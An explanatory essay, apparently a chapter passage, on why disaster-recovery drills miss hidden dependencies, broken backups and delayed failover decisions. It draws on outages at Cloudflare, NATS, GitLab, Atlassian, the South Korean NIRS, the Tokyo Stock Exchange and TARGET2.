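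Without the error logs from the crashed routers, staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse.

A tabletop exercise could have found some of this if a facilitator had asked how staff would phone one another with the Rogers network down. To find out whether engineers could reach a dead core router, Rogers would have needed a system test in which they tried to reach one without using the core. Xona Partners recommend that Rogers widen its incident drills. They also recommend that it test emergency roaming, which lets customers reach 9-1-1 through another operator, with the radio masts working but the core down, as happened in 2022.

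Earlier successes had also made the change that caused the outage look safer than it was. The change was part of the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade that Rogers had first rated as high risk. After the previous phases went well, the company's risk formula reduced the rating to low, and staff no longer had to test the change in a laboratory. Those successes were poor evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because none of the earlier phases had caused such a flood.

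### Testing some of the sites

At Facebook and Rogers, the dependency left out was a network. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had left part of a building out of its drills.

Cloudflare used three data centres in Oregon to run the systems that let customers change their settings. If one failed, the other two were supposed to keep the important services going. The company had tested this by taking each of the two smaller sites offline, and then both together. At the third and largest site, it had switched off only the machines that belonged to the shared cluster, while the other machines, which were not supposed to matter, kept running.

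On 2 November 2023, Cloudflare's third site lost power. Prince (2023) reports in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that two log-processing systems ran only at that site and that some services in the shared cluster couldn't work without them. Some newer products had never joined the cluster. Cloudflare moved services to a standby site in Europe and had most of the settings systems stable about six hours after the failure, but did not restore everything until 4 November.

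The supplier that owned the building added to the delay. It first told Cloudflare of a problem 44 minutes after Cloudflare's routers there went offline. The supplier's generators had to be restarted manually. Its employees told Prince unofficially that the door-access system had no battery backup and that the only technician on duty had been in the job for a week. Cloudflare could have run a drill that switched off all its own machines in the building without discovering any of these problems.

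Five months later the same building lost power again. Cloudflare had since moved its databases, added capacity and, in February 2024, successfully tested losing the site. According to *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024), this time customers could change their settings again after seven minutes, without any action by staff. Restarting the site took about 10 hours instead of 72. The analytics service still depended on that building and, as the company expected, was down for much of the day.

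The same failure rarely occurs at the same site both before and after a full test. The rebuilding probably accounts for most of the improvement, since a test alone doesn't move a database. But the February test exposed a flaw in how Cloudflare delivered logs to customers, and the fix held during the March failure.

*Worth Reading* (2023), a network engineer's commentary on the first outage, argues that an organization won't find hidden and circular dependencies without a full recovery test. Meta's experience with BellJar suggests this is too strong, because a simulation can find many of them. Neither method permanently rules out such dependencies. After two further outages in late 2025, Cloudflare set out to remove circular dependencies that affected access to its internal tools and had slowed its response to past incidents, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare has since reported completing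 this work, including new procedures for emergency access.

TSB, a British bank, tested only one of two data centres before moving its five million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. About 1.9 million of them were shut out of their accounts, and QA Financial puts the eventual cost at an estimated £330 million. The testing was preparation for a launch rather than a recovery drill, but it left out part of the system, as partial drills do.

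Sabis, the IT company of TSB's Spanish parent, had recommended testing only one data centre to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, which describes a report by the law firm Slaughter and May. A test of one site can replace a test of the other only if the two are the same. TSB had specified identical data centres, but their settings differed in some areas. In a statement quoted by IT Europa, the bank's board, which disputed other parts of the law firm's report, called this a key cause of the extent of the disruption. There were also coding and capacity problems, so testing the second site might not have prevented the failure.

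TSB's senior management and board also seem not to have been told about the omission. Paul Pester, the bank's former chief executive, responded that if the findings were right, Sabis had kept the decision from him and the board. He said they would never have gone ahead had they known, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Pester had an obvious interest in saying so, but a board that hears only that testing is complete has no reason to ask about a second data centre.

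### Backups that fail for the same reason

A company can test every site and still have a backup that fails whenever the primary does. This happened on 28 August 2023 to NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

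The software had to work out where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It picked Deauville in France, which has the code DVL, and checked that DVL appeared in the airline's original plan. The code was there, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave the UK before entering it. The software stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

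Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

The primary and backup had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The review panel calls the result a common mode failure. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, replied that the backup was mainly intended for hardware faults. If engineers had run a failover drill by switching off the primary machine, it would have passed, and the pass would have been good evidence that the backup could take over after a hardware fault. To expose the software weakness, they would have had to give the backup the same input that had stopped the primary. Any input that caused a critical error would probably have worked, so they did not need to foresee this particular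 flight plan.

Running different software on the backup would be a more thorough remedy, but it is expensive to develop and to prove safe. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of another air traffic service that did this for flight plans. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the backup receive data that had already stopped the primary.

Several dependencies then slowed the repair. It was a public holiday, so the system's specialist was on call at home. When remote fixes failed, the specialist took an hour and a half to reach the site, where the system's design made it hard to verify their password. NATS didn't ask the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. An unannounced drill on a holiday, including a call to the manufacturer,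 could have measured most of these delays even if nobody knew about the software fault.

NATS had another major failure on 8 September 2026, which disrupted more than 2,000 flights. NATS (2026) attributes it to an old, previously unknown defect in a different system, unrelated to the 2023 defect. Controllers followed fallback procedures they had practised, such as manually handing aircraft over to neighbouring centres, and kept flights safe at a much lower capacity. In ITPro's *Third time lucky*, an executive at the security company Qualys points out that all 34 recommendations from the 2023 review had been closed less than three months earlier. Those recommendations came from one failure, so completing them provided limited evidence about faults elsewhere.

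The Dallas outage of 19 September 2025 involved a backup path for data. Controllers lost data links that supported their radar, radio and computer systems, and flights at the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines alone cancelled more than 530 flights that day, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed multiple failures in a service provided by the telecoms company Frontier. Aviation Week's *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions* reports that the FAA also said oversight by its contractor L3Harris had "failed to ensure that redundancies in the system functioned properly". CBS News describes a letter in which American's chief operating officer wrote that the FAA had traced the problem to two cut fibre-optic cables, which affected both the primary and secondary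 paths.

Even if both cables were later cut, a drill that switched to the second path might have worked perfectly the week before. Someone would also have needed to check whether one accident, or two close together, could damage both cables.

Four months earlier, an FAA official had described how, after outages affecting the New York area, the agency worked with its telecoms suppliers to make sure the backups there worked. During a brief outage that May, the backup path came on and no critical service was lost, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025). That was evidence about the links serving New York. In its statement on Dallas, the FAA did not say whether anyone had ever deliberately cut the primary path there to test the backup.

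## Skipped restores: backups that nobody has restored in full

A backup, like a spare network path, can look sound until somebody needs it. The payroll company has four years of nightly backups but has never rebuilt its service from one, and surveys and audits suggest that many other organizations haven't either. The backup software's morning success report shows that a copy was written, but recovery also requires reading that copy back on other machines, fast enough to be useful.

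### From the nightly job to a working service

First, the backup job has to run. A scheduling program on a server starts it at 01:00. If an engineer replaced that server and forgot to copy the schedule across, the job doesn't start, and no error message appears because the program that would have sent one never ran.

A backup script can record a success after storing an almost empty file. Many backup scripts chain two programs, one that reads the database and one that compresses the result. By default, common command shells report only whether the last program in the chain succeeded. If the first program fails immediately, the second has nothing to compress but still finishes without an error, so the script records a success.

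The software versions must also be compatible. The program that reads the database to make the backup must work with the version the company runs now, and the company must still have software that can load the backup file later. A routine database upgrade can break either condition.

When one of these steps fails, an alert has to reach a person. If the software sends messages only about failures, staff can't tell whether a night passed without problems or the message got lost. People also miss alerts that do arrive. In November 2023 an outage hit 189 South Korean government systems, and The Asia Business Daily describes an audit that found staff had been unaware of an equipment alert for about seven hours.

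Backup software often encrypts files with a public key, which can lock a file but not unlock it. The private key that unlocks it isn't needed until someone restores the backup, so a company could lose that key and go on for years making intact backups that it can't read.

Copying the data back can also take too long. A nightly job may send only the day's changes, but a full restoration has to fetch everything. The shortest possible time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the slowest link or disk. If the payroll company has two terabytes in the vault and can read them at 60 megabits a second, copying takes about 74 hours. To meet its four-hour objective, it would need more than 1,100 megabits a second, even if no other step took any time.

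Finally, the restored parts must be consistent with one another. Suppose the database was copied at 01:00 and the payslip documents at 03:00. Both copies load without errors, but the restored service holds payslips for payments that are not in the database.

A message that last night's job succeeded shows that the job ran and that its messages get through. If the engineers wrote the script well, it may also show that the file contains data. The nightly job doesn't depend on the private key, the copying time or the agreement between parts, so a backup with a fault in any of these would produce the same message as a good one. The company's 1,460 or so success messages therefore leave the chance of such a fault about the same.

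### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In 2017 a GitLab engineer accidentally deleted much of the live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why restoring it was hard.

That evening, heavy traffic, some of it spam, broke the copying of data from the primary database server to the secondary. Engineers emptied the secondary's data directory, which they had to do before restarting the copying. When the copying still wouldn't start, one of them decided to empty the directory again. At about 23:30 the engineer ran the delete command on the primary by mistake and stopped it after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

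GitLab had four ways of copying its data that night. Each was in a different state, and one of them worked, although people often say that all of the company's backups failed.

The daily database dump, a file meant to hold the database's full contents, was the backup that failed silently. GitLab's database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the dump job ran on a different server with no database on it. GitLab's packaging software therefore could not detect the version and defaulted to the tools for 9.2, which stopped with an error every time. The server emailed a warning, but the receiving mail system rejected the message because it lacked the required authentication. When staff went to the cloud storage for a dump, they found it empty. There were no older dumps either, probably because GitLab deletes them automatically.

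The table shows all four methods and whether a trial restore would have helped.

| Method | State on 31 January | What a trial restore would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Daily database dump | Failing, with no file in storage | The failure, at the first attempt |
| Daily disk snapshots by the cloud provider | Running for file servers, never switched on for the database | That there was nothing to restore |
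| Replication to a second server | Broken that evening, and staff had wiped the copy | Nothing, since it worked until that evening |
| Daily disk snapshot loaded into a test system | Working | Slow copying and some missing settings |

GitLab had not switched on the cloud provider's snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. It also had reason not to rely on snapshots, since restoring one had once taken more than a week. The second server was meant for failover, not for protection against data loss.

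The fourth method was meant to give engineers realistic data for testing software. The automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old, but at 17:20 an engineer had made an extra one by hand for a load test. GitLab recovered from that copy, which was about six hours old. Without the planned load test, it would have lost almost a full day of changes.

The test system's cheap, slow disks delivered about 60 megabits a second, and copying the data took around 18 hours. The copy also lacked customers' webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of a change. GitLab removes these whenever it loads a snapshot into the test system, so that tests don't trigger real actions. Engineers had to recover the webhooks separately from the original snapshot, and they finished at about 18:00 on 1 February.

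GitLab permanently lost just over six hours of database changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stores it separately on file servers, so some projects had code there but no record in the restored database. GitLab recreated those projects in a basic form, without their discussions. It also moved the database's counters forward by 100,000 so that no new record would reuse a lost record's number.

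GitLab says nobody regularly tested the dumps because nobody was responsible for them. Anyone who looked in the storage could have seen that it was empty, without doing a full restore. But only someone who copied the whole database back would have found out that the slow disks made this take most of a day.

### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking program Jira, did practise restores. On 5 April 2022, one of its teams ran a script to remove an old app from customers' sites, each of which holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. The team had received the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, so the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. These figures come from the company's own review, Atlassian (2022), which corrects an earlier estimate of about 400 customers.

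The script had passed two checks. It ran without trouble in a test environment, where the wrong identifiers didn't exist. It then worked on 30 real sites, whose identifiers the team had collected before the misunderstanding. These checks tested the script but not the list of identifiers it would use next.

According to the review, Atlassian continuously tested whether it could restore its backups, and it regularly rolled back data for single customers or small groups who had deleted something by accident. It had also tested for the loss of a database or a data centre. But it could not restore all the connected products of hundreds of customers at once.

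Atlassian had prepared for smaller and larger restores than the one it needed. Each of its databases holds many customers' data. Rolling a whole database back to the morning of 5 April would have erased the later work of unaffected customers, so engineers had to extract each deleted customer's records and put them back into a system that others were using. Atlassian says it could have restored every customer to a new, empty environment, but that would not have solved this problem either.

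The engineers also had to change their method because of the scale. At first they created a new site for each deleted one, as they had done before for small numbers. Each new site had new identifiers, so they had to replace the old ones throughout the customer's data and coordinate with the makers of outside apps. The procedure had about 70 steps and took roughly 48 hours for a batch of sites. On the fifth day, after calculating that it would take three weeks in all, they proposed a second method that kept the old identifiers and removed more than half of the earlier steps. It took about 12 hours a site. Restoring 883 sites one after another would still have taken more than 14 months, so the recovery depended almost entirely on restoring sites in parallel, which a drill with one site can't test.

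The deletion also removed contact details, and the support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it to report that their site had disappeared. A drill that restored one site for a customer already in touch with support would not have revealed this problem.

Atlassian meant to restore its main databases to a point five minutes before the deletion, but for 57 customers whose sites it restored early on, staff picked some backups by hand and loaded older copies. An audit after the restores found the error, and the company says it then recovered the rest of the data. It met its recovery point objective of one hour but missed its recovery time objective.

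Atlassian's smaller restores had shown that the backups were readable and had given engineers a procedure they could start to automate on the first day. GitLab had no such procedure for its dumps. But Atlassian's experience with single sites was poor evidence of how long it would take to restore several hundred.

### The South Korean government fire, September 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries out of a server room in Daejeon, at a centre of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computers for South Korean government agencies. The room burned out. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), records that all 709 systems at the centre stopped. Staff restored the last of them 95 days later.

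Most of the systems had no standby. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports figures that a lawmaker's office released five days after the fire, when the count stood at 647 systems. Of these, 28 had a second server ready to take over and 19 had only a copy of their storage. None of the 96 systems in the burned room had a second server. The state auditors later found that 54 of the 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery and that staff had used it for seven. The two counts are compatible if the auditors included both second servers and storage copies, since 47 of the 647 systems (7.3%) had one or the other, close to the auditors' 54 of 709 (7.6%).

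Officials knew about this gap. The committee interviewed staff of an agency that had asked NIRS in March 2024 to set up disaster recovery for a system in the most important class. A month later NIRS replied that it couldn't do this until it had settled its policy. The Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter’s Notebook] Government Measures That Missed the Mark* quotes an interior ministry official who thought it better to wait for a final design than to pay for the wrong one. Waiting can be a sound way to buy equipment, but the systems need some cheaper protection in the meantime.

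NIRS had also knowingly left the G-Drive, a shared store for civil servants' work documents, out of its backups. 김 (2026) reports in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* that the auditors found NIRS had excluded the G-Drive and a fire-service data set because they were large and unstructured, and that both are permanently lost. About 191,000 people at 74 agencies reportedly lost the documents they had saved on the G-Drive. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* puts the loss at 858 terabytes. The engineers who ran the drive had no reason to think it was backed up, though many of the people who saved files there may have assumed it was.

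Other data looked safer than it was. NIRS said that it backed up more than 60% of its major systems' data every day and made an offline copy every month, but only 352 systems had a copy at another site. In *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, a report for the news agency Newspim, 김 writes that the auditors found 237 of 690 backup units in the same room as the originals, and that some systems lost both copies in the fire. The Herald's account implies that all 237 did, which is unlikely because the room that burned held only 96 systems.

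A backup in the same room as the original data would pass an ordinary trial restore, because the room would be intact. A drill would have found this fault only if its organizers had declared the room lost and forbidden the use of anything in it.

Early public statements were too optimistic. The day after the fire, The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* (2025) reported that NIRS had disaster recovery in place for its servers and that only the disaster recovery for its cloud systems was unfinished. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that on 29 September the government expected to recover the 96 destroyed systems within a month.

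An NIRS official told the committee that restoring backups by hand and bringing in new equipment took a long time. The cabinet approved the first emergency money, most of it for replacement machines, 25 days after the fire. A successful trial restore onto one spare server would not have shown where the government could get enough servers to fill a room. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화* reports that staff also spent a great deal of time filling in the data created between the last backup and the fire.

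The order of recovery was also a problem. NIRS's 2025 manual set no target times for different classes of system, so staff began with the worst-damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The state auditors, the Board of Audit and Inspection, put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs. The centre itself had estimated 59.7 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

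Accounts of the audit mention no trial restore of any system at the centre. The only earlier drills they mention are fire drills, which the Newspim report describes as a formality that lasted about ten minutes on average and never covered a battery fire. NIRS wrote instructions for battery fires in October 2024, but they stayed on one employee's computer and never reached the rest of the staff.

### Where a restore drill should start

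Different drills would have helped in the three cases. GitLab needed to load one dump on a spare machine from time to time. After the outage, it set out to automate such tests and name an owner for them. Atlassian needed a much larger drill than the ones it held, and it promised regular exercises that restore all products for a large set of sites.

In Daejeon, a drill that began with the list of backups would have missed the G-Drive, because it wasn't on the list. The organizers would have had to start with the services people use and ask for each one to be restored. The payroll company could do the same by having a clerk, rather than the backup engineer, choose what to restore.

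At another NIRS centre, in Daegu, the cloud companies have chosen to copy data continuously to a distant site instead of carrying tapes there about once a month, according to ZDNet Korea. This should leave far less data to reconstruct after a fire, but a mistaken deletion like GitLab's would also erase the data at the distant site unless the companies keep older versions there.

The South Korean government is now spending heavily on standby systems. 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, describes a ministry plan of 2 October 2026 to recover the most important systems within an hour of a disaster. Three days later, 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*, reported that 20 of the police's 25 important systems still had no separate recovery system, and that some would get one only when money became available.

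The committee also wants agencies that have a disaster recovery system to be required to run a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. Its model is Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company that cuts the power to its headquarters without warning for such drills. But the committee's definition of a disaster recovery system excludes backups, even those stored at another site. Of the 8,207 still-unprotected systems its plan covers, 7,373 would get only an off-site backup. As worded, the rule doesn't clearly require anyone to try restoring those backups.

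## Standby sites that were not used when needed

A standby site avoids most of the delay of restoring from backups, which is one reason the South Korean government is now paying for many of them. But someone has to decide to use the site, and most drills start after that decision has been made.

The payroll company's Saturday drill took 2 hours 50 minutes. Its four-hour objective runs from the moment of failure, so staff have 70 minutes to notice the failure, diagnose it and decide what to do. On the night of the flood the director decided after 50 minutes, but hers was an easy case. She knew the cause and expected the eastern site to be down for two days. Most decisions involve more doubt:

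- The cause may be unclear, so nobody knows whether the western copy is damaged too.
- Switching may lose recent data.
- Engineers may hope to repair the primary sooner than they could start the standby.
- Customers, banks and suppliers may be unable to connect to the standby.
- A director may fear more blame for a switch that goes wrong than for waiting.

Some standbys at exchanges and payment systems have stayed idle because the equipment failed to switch, and others because people chose not to switch. Accounts of an outage don't always make clear which happened.

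### A failed automatic switch in Tokyo

On 1 October 2020 the Tokyo Stock Exchange (TSE) lost a whole day of trading after a memory card failed in a disk device that many of its servers shared. A standby device should have taken over within 30 seconds but did not. Although this was a machine rather than a site, the exchange depended on the switch in the same way.

*Investigation Report* (2020), by independent outside directors of Japan Exchange Group, the exchange's parent company, explains why the switch failed. The devices exchanged "heartbeat" messages, and if one device's messages stopped, the other took over 15 seconds later. A failing device could also send a "panic" message, which made the other take over at once. Fujitsu, the exchange's supplier, had turned off the immediate takeover. According to the manual, the heartbeat takeover would still work. That was true of an older model,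 but the manufacturer had since changed the device. With the immediate takeover off, a panic message that arrived before the heartbeats stopped now blocked both kinds of takeover.

Before launch, TSE and Fujitsu had tested the switchover by cutting off the heartbeats, and operations continued as planned. They assumed this test also covered a device that had stopped working, so they never tested what happened after a panic message.

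Staff then had to force the switch by hand. Nobody was reluctant to switch, but staff had no prepared commands. They made their first attempt 72 minutes after the first alarm. Five attempts failed before one worked at 09:26, 26 minutes after the market should have opened. A drill that began with the automatic switch already broken would probably have shown that staff lacked the commands.

### TARGET2's delayed switch to Italy

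In 2020 banks used TARGET2, a system run by the euro area's central banks, to settle an average of €1.8 trillion a day. It had four sites, two in each of two regions. The operators had never switched sites in live use since the launch in November 2007, according to the European Central Bank's *TARGET Annual Report 2020*, but then had to do so twice in under three months.

On 11 August, staff worked at almost the same time on power units that were supposed to back each other up, and settlement stopped. The operators began switching to the second site in the same region about two and a half hours later. That site was running within an hour, but further faults there kept some users from regaining access until 21:51.

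According to *TARGET2 incident on 23 October 2020* (Erl, 2020), a software defect in a network device stopped settlement at about 14:40 that day. Crisis managers held their first call at 15:15. At 16:30 staff reported that a separate contingency system was also unavailable. They kept trying to switch to the second German site until 20:30, when they reported that this was not feasible. The managers then ordered a switch to Italy.

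The table divides each outage into three stages. A drill that begins with the order to switch and ends when the standby is running measures only the middle stage.

| Outage | Failure to start of switch | Start of switch to running standby | Running standby to normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company's flood (invented) | 50 min | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 30 min |
| TARGET2, 11 August 2020 | 2 h 35 min | 1 h | 5 h 6 min |
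| TARGET2, 23 October 2020 | 5 h 50 min | 2 h | 2 h 50 min |
| Tokyo, 1 October 2020 | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 10 min | Until the next trading day |

On 23 October the middle stage took up less than a fifth of the outage. In the last stage, payment settlement resumed and then stopped again, and staff had to restart messaging servers by hand, according to the ECB's *TARGET2 incident on 23 October 2020* (2020). The ECB also asked banks to check their records against the system's and report any mismatch.

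The delay before the switch was partly technical, because the nearby site could not take over. Managers might also have turned to Italy sooner, but it is unclear from the timeline alone whether they were reluctant to switch or whether each attempt in Germany seemed close to working.

The operators held regular recovery tests, but the consultancy Deloitte, which reviewed the year's incidents for the ECB, found weaknesses in failover and recovery testing, among other areas (ECB, 2021). *TARGET Services incidents in 2020 and ECB response* (Katsalirou, 2021) reports that Deloitte gave none of its 40 findings the highest severity rating but considered them likely symptoms of larger problems in organization and control. TARGET2 had been fully available in eight of its 13 years, but nobody had needed to switch sites in any of them, so its earlier reliability was little guide to how a switch would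 go.

### Users who were not ready

As Hurricane Sandy approached New York on Sunday 28 October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to close its trading floor and move all trading to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange it owned. *Why the NYSE flip-flopped on electronic trading* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the NYSE maintained all day that trading would go ahead, then reversed its decision. US stock markets stayed shut for two days, which Institutional Investor's *Even with a disaster recovery plan, NYSE faltered after Sandy* calls the longest weather-related closure since 1888. The same article reports that the rival exchanges Nasdaq and BATS had been ready to open on Monday.

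The NYSE had tested its system in March, but not all of its member brokers took part, according to Treasury & Risk's *Sandy shows Wall Street no less vulnerable* (2012). Five people with direct knowledge told the publication that using the contingency plan would have forced banks and brokers to send programmers into the city on Sunday night to write and test code. The NYSE said Arca was ready, but other trading platforms reportedly didn't trust the plan, according to InvestmentNews' *NYSE's contingency planning under fire after Sandy*.

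These are press accounts, based partly on unnamed sources. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, later investigated the same issue. Its *Targeted Examination Letter on Business Continuity Plans* asked firms whether they had been ready to trade on Arca that Monday, what would have prevented them from doing so, and whether they had taken part in earlier tests. The questions don't establish how many firms were unready.

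Closing the markets was defensible by Sunday night, because the alternative was to rely on code that programmers had written overnight in a city preparing for a hurricane. But the NYSE and its members had had seven months since the March test to prepare. Fin24 reports that during the closure the NYSE announced a simpler fallback, in which Arca would trade NYSE-listed shares as usual while the NYSE stayed closed. This probably required less new work from brokers.

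The market stayed shut after the disk switch finally worked because Tokyo's brokers were also unready. TSE's normal commands for halting trading and its emergency backup command all used files on the failed disk device, so staff cut the network connection to brokers just before 09:00. But the system had been accepting orders since 08:00, and at 09:00 it began matching them into trades.

If staff had simply restored the connection, brokers would have received reports of trades that TSE had already declared invalid. Restarting the system would have erased those trades along with the orders, but brokers would then have had to resend the orders without having received the expiry notices their software expected.

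TSE asked brokers whether they could do this. Those that could were all foreign firms and accounted for only about 38% of trading value, below the 50% in the exchange's contingency plan. A company that supplied software to many smaller brokers had never tested it. TSE itself had never resumed trading after such a restart, even in its test environment. At 11:45 it announced that trading would not resume that day.

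The outside directors judged this decision reasonable because both ways of reopening risked further confusion. They also concluded that trading might have resumed the same day if TSE had anticipated the situation and had written and tested a procedure for it. A drill that ended when the second disk took over would not have revealed this problem, which lay in the brokers' systems and the rules for reopening.

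### Conflicting explanations in India

On 24 February 2021, index prices from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) stopped at about 10:06, but trading continued until the exchange halted it at 11:40, according to the broker Zerodha's *When NSE was down for almost the entire trading day* (2021). Money9's *Finance ministry asks SEBI to address issues that led to NSE outage* reports that trading resumed at 15:30, and the exchanges extended the session to 17:00. NSE did not move trading to its recovery site in Chennai during the almost four-hour halt.

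The explanations conflict. NSE said both its telecoms suppliers were having problems. DCD's *India's regulator investigates stock exchange disaster recovery arrangements after Feb 24 outage* adds that data had reportedly not reached the recovery site, so trading from there was impossible. The Leaflet, which is critical of the exchange, writes that NSE did not explain why it had not used Chennai, and that India's central bank seemed to place the problem at NSE's clearing house. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), later told NSE to connect its trading system to a second clearing system at another exchange's data centre, according to The Hindu (2021). That instruction is consistent with the central bank's apparent explanation but doesn't prove it.

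It is therefore unclear whether NSE's managers were unable to switch to Chennai or chose not to. If the data was missing there, they were right not to trade from that site, and the failure was in copying the data to it. A drill that first paused trading and waited for the last data to arrive could have passed without revealing such a gap.

SEBI's technical advisers wanted NSE's board to determine why managers had not switched within the required time and to assign individual responsibility, according to Moneylife's *SEBI TAC Questions Failure of NSE Management in Shifting Operations* (2021). The head of the Tokyo exchange resigned over its outage (Umekawa, 2020, *Tokyo Stock Exchange CEO to resign over October system failure*). Waiting may therefore not protect a manager from blame. But punishing people for waiting could push the next manager to switch to a site that lacks the day's data.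 SEBI's advisers also called for unannounced live trading sessions from recovery sites (SEBI, 2021), which would let managers practise switching before an emergency.

### When waiting is right

Waiting can shorten an outage even when the standby works. Suppose that switching takes S hours, and engineers see a probability q of finishing a repair within the next t hours. If they switch now, the outage lasts another S hours. If they first spend t hours on the repair, and switch only if it fails, the outage lasts another t + (1 − q)S hours on average. Waiting is therefore better when:

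q > t / S

On 23 October 2020, full settlement resumed 4 hours 50 minutes after TARGET2's operators began the switch to Italy. Given how long the switch took, another half-hour of work in Germany was worthwhile if it had more than about a 10% chance of success, so the early waiting is easy to defend. But each failed attempt should lower the estimated chance of success, and engineers who feel half an hour from success at 15:30 may still feel that way at 19:30. Setting a deadline in advance protects against this. At the payroll company, the deadline would be 70 minutes after the failure, or earlier if the standby needs extra time to carry a full load.

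The formula includes only time, not the state of the data. On 27 February 2025, concern about the data reportedly delayed the repair of T2, the successor to TARGET2. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in its statement *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) that a hardware defect affected T2S, the linked system for securities, from 08:07 and T2 from 10:15. The outage lasted roughly seven hours, according to Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion euro payment system* (2025). The outage delayed salaries and welfare payments.

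Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) reports that the ECB first suspected the database and only later found that an infrastructure component was at fault. TechSpot's *European Central Bank payment system crash delayed salaries* explains that the ECB ruled out failover after the first diagnosis because switching would have reproduced a database fault at the backup. Staff worked through transactions by hand and didn't find the real cause until the afternoon. The operators of T2S then switched sites to get around the faulty hardware, according to Clearstream's customer notice *T2S* (2025).

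A critic writing on Finextra, a financial technology site, argues that the ECB should have switched to the other region once its main system and first standby were both unavailable. That would probably have been right for a hardware fault. But if TechSpot's account is correct, the operators thought the database was damaged, so waiting was reasonable and their main error was the diagnosis. The ECB said its analysis would look for ways to find the cause of such failures sooner.

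Switching sites can't remove a software fault that both sites share, as at NATS, even if staff diagnose it correctly. Both sites may also have shared the fault behind T2's outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, which the ECB attributed to a software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. Staff fixed the July outage in under an hour, less time than either of TARGET2's site switches in 2020 took.

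The payroll company could reduce the doubt without committing to a switch. While some engineers work on the eastern site, others could stop the automatic copying, start the western database with no customers connected and check whether its records are sound. If the eastern repair succeeds, they shut down the western database and resume copying. If it fails, the director knows whether the standby's data is usable, and part of the switch is already done. To practise this, drill organizers could give the director only the alarms, without telling her the cause or whether she will need to switch.

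## Why organizations avoid full-scale tests, and how some run them

If the director doesn't know whether she will need to switch, the drill may end with 400 employers running on the western site on an ordinary working day. Many companies won't go that far. When asked why, managers mostly mention time and money. Realistic tests have also caused accidents, and the manager who orders one may have more to lose from it than the company does.

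### The reasons managers give

APMdigest, a trade publication, describes an August 2018 survey by Spiceworks, an online community for IT staff. Of the 762 respondents, 23% said their organization never tested its recovery plan. In that group, 61% cited a lack of time, 53% cited a lack of resources, and 34% said disaster recovery wasn't a priority.

These reasons overlap. A department with no time for a test has made time for other work, so "no time" may be a polite way of saying "low priority". Fear of failing the test is not among the three reasons, but few managers would volunteer it.

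Money may matter less than the survey suggests. Marc Staimer, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, considers testing one of the cheapest ways for a business to learn how prepared it is, but says most of the businesses he meets skip it. He adds that a test brings in no revenue and takes up staff time. In Forrester's latest survey, organizations that spent more on disaster recovery were no more confident in it. The confident ones more often mentioned automation, frequent plan updates and regular testing. The evidence is weak, because only a few dozen respondents took part and they rated themselves.

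### Tests that did harm

The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 began during a test of emergency power. If the reactor unit lost its electricity supply, its cooling-water pumps would be without power for a time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers wanted to know whether the turbine's remaining momentum could drive the pumps in the meantime. An earlier attempt had failed because the turbine's output fell too quickly, so they repeated the test with new voltage regulators.

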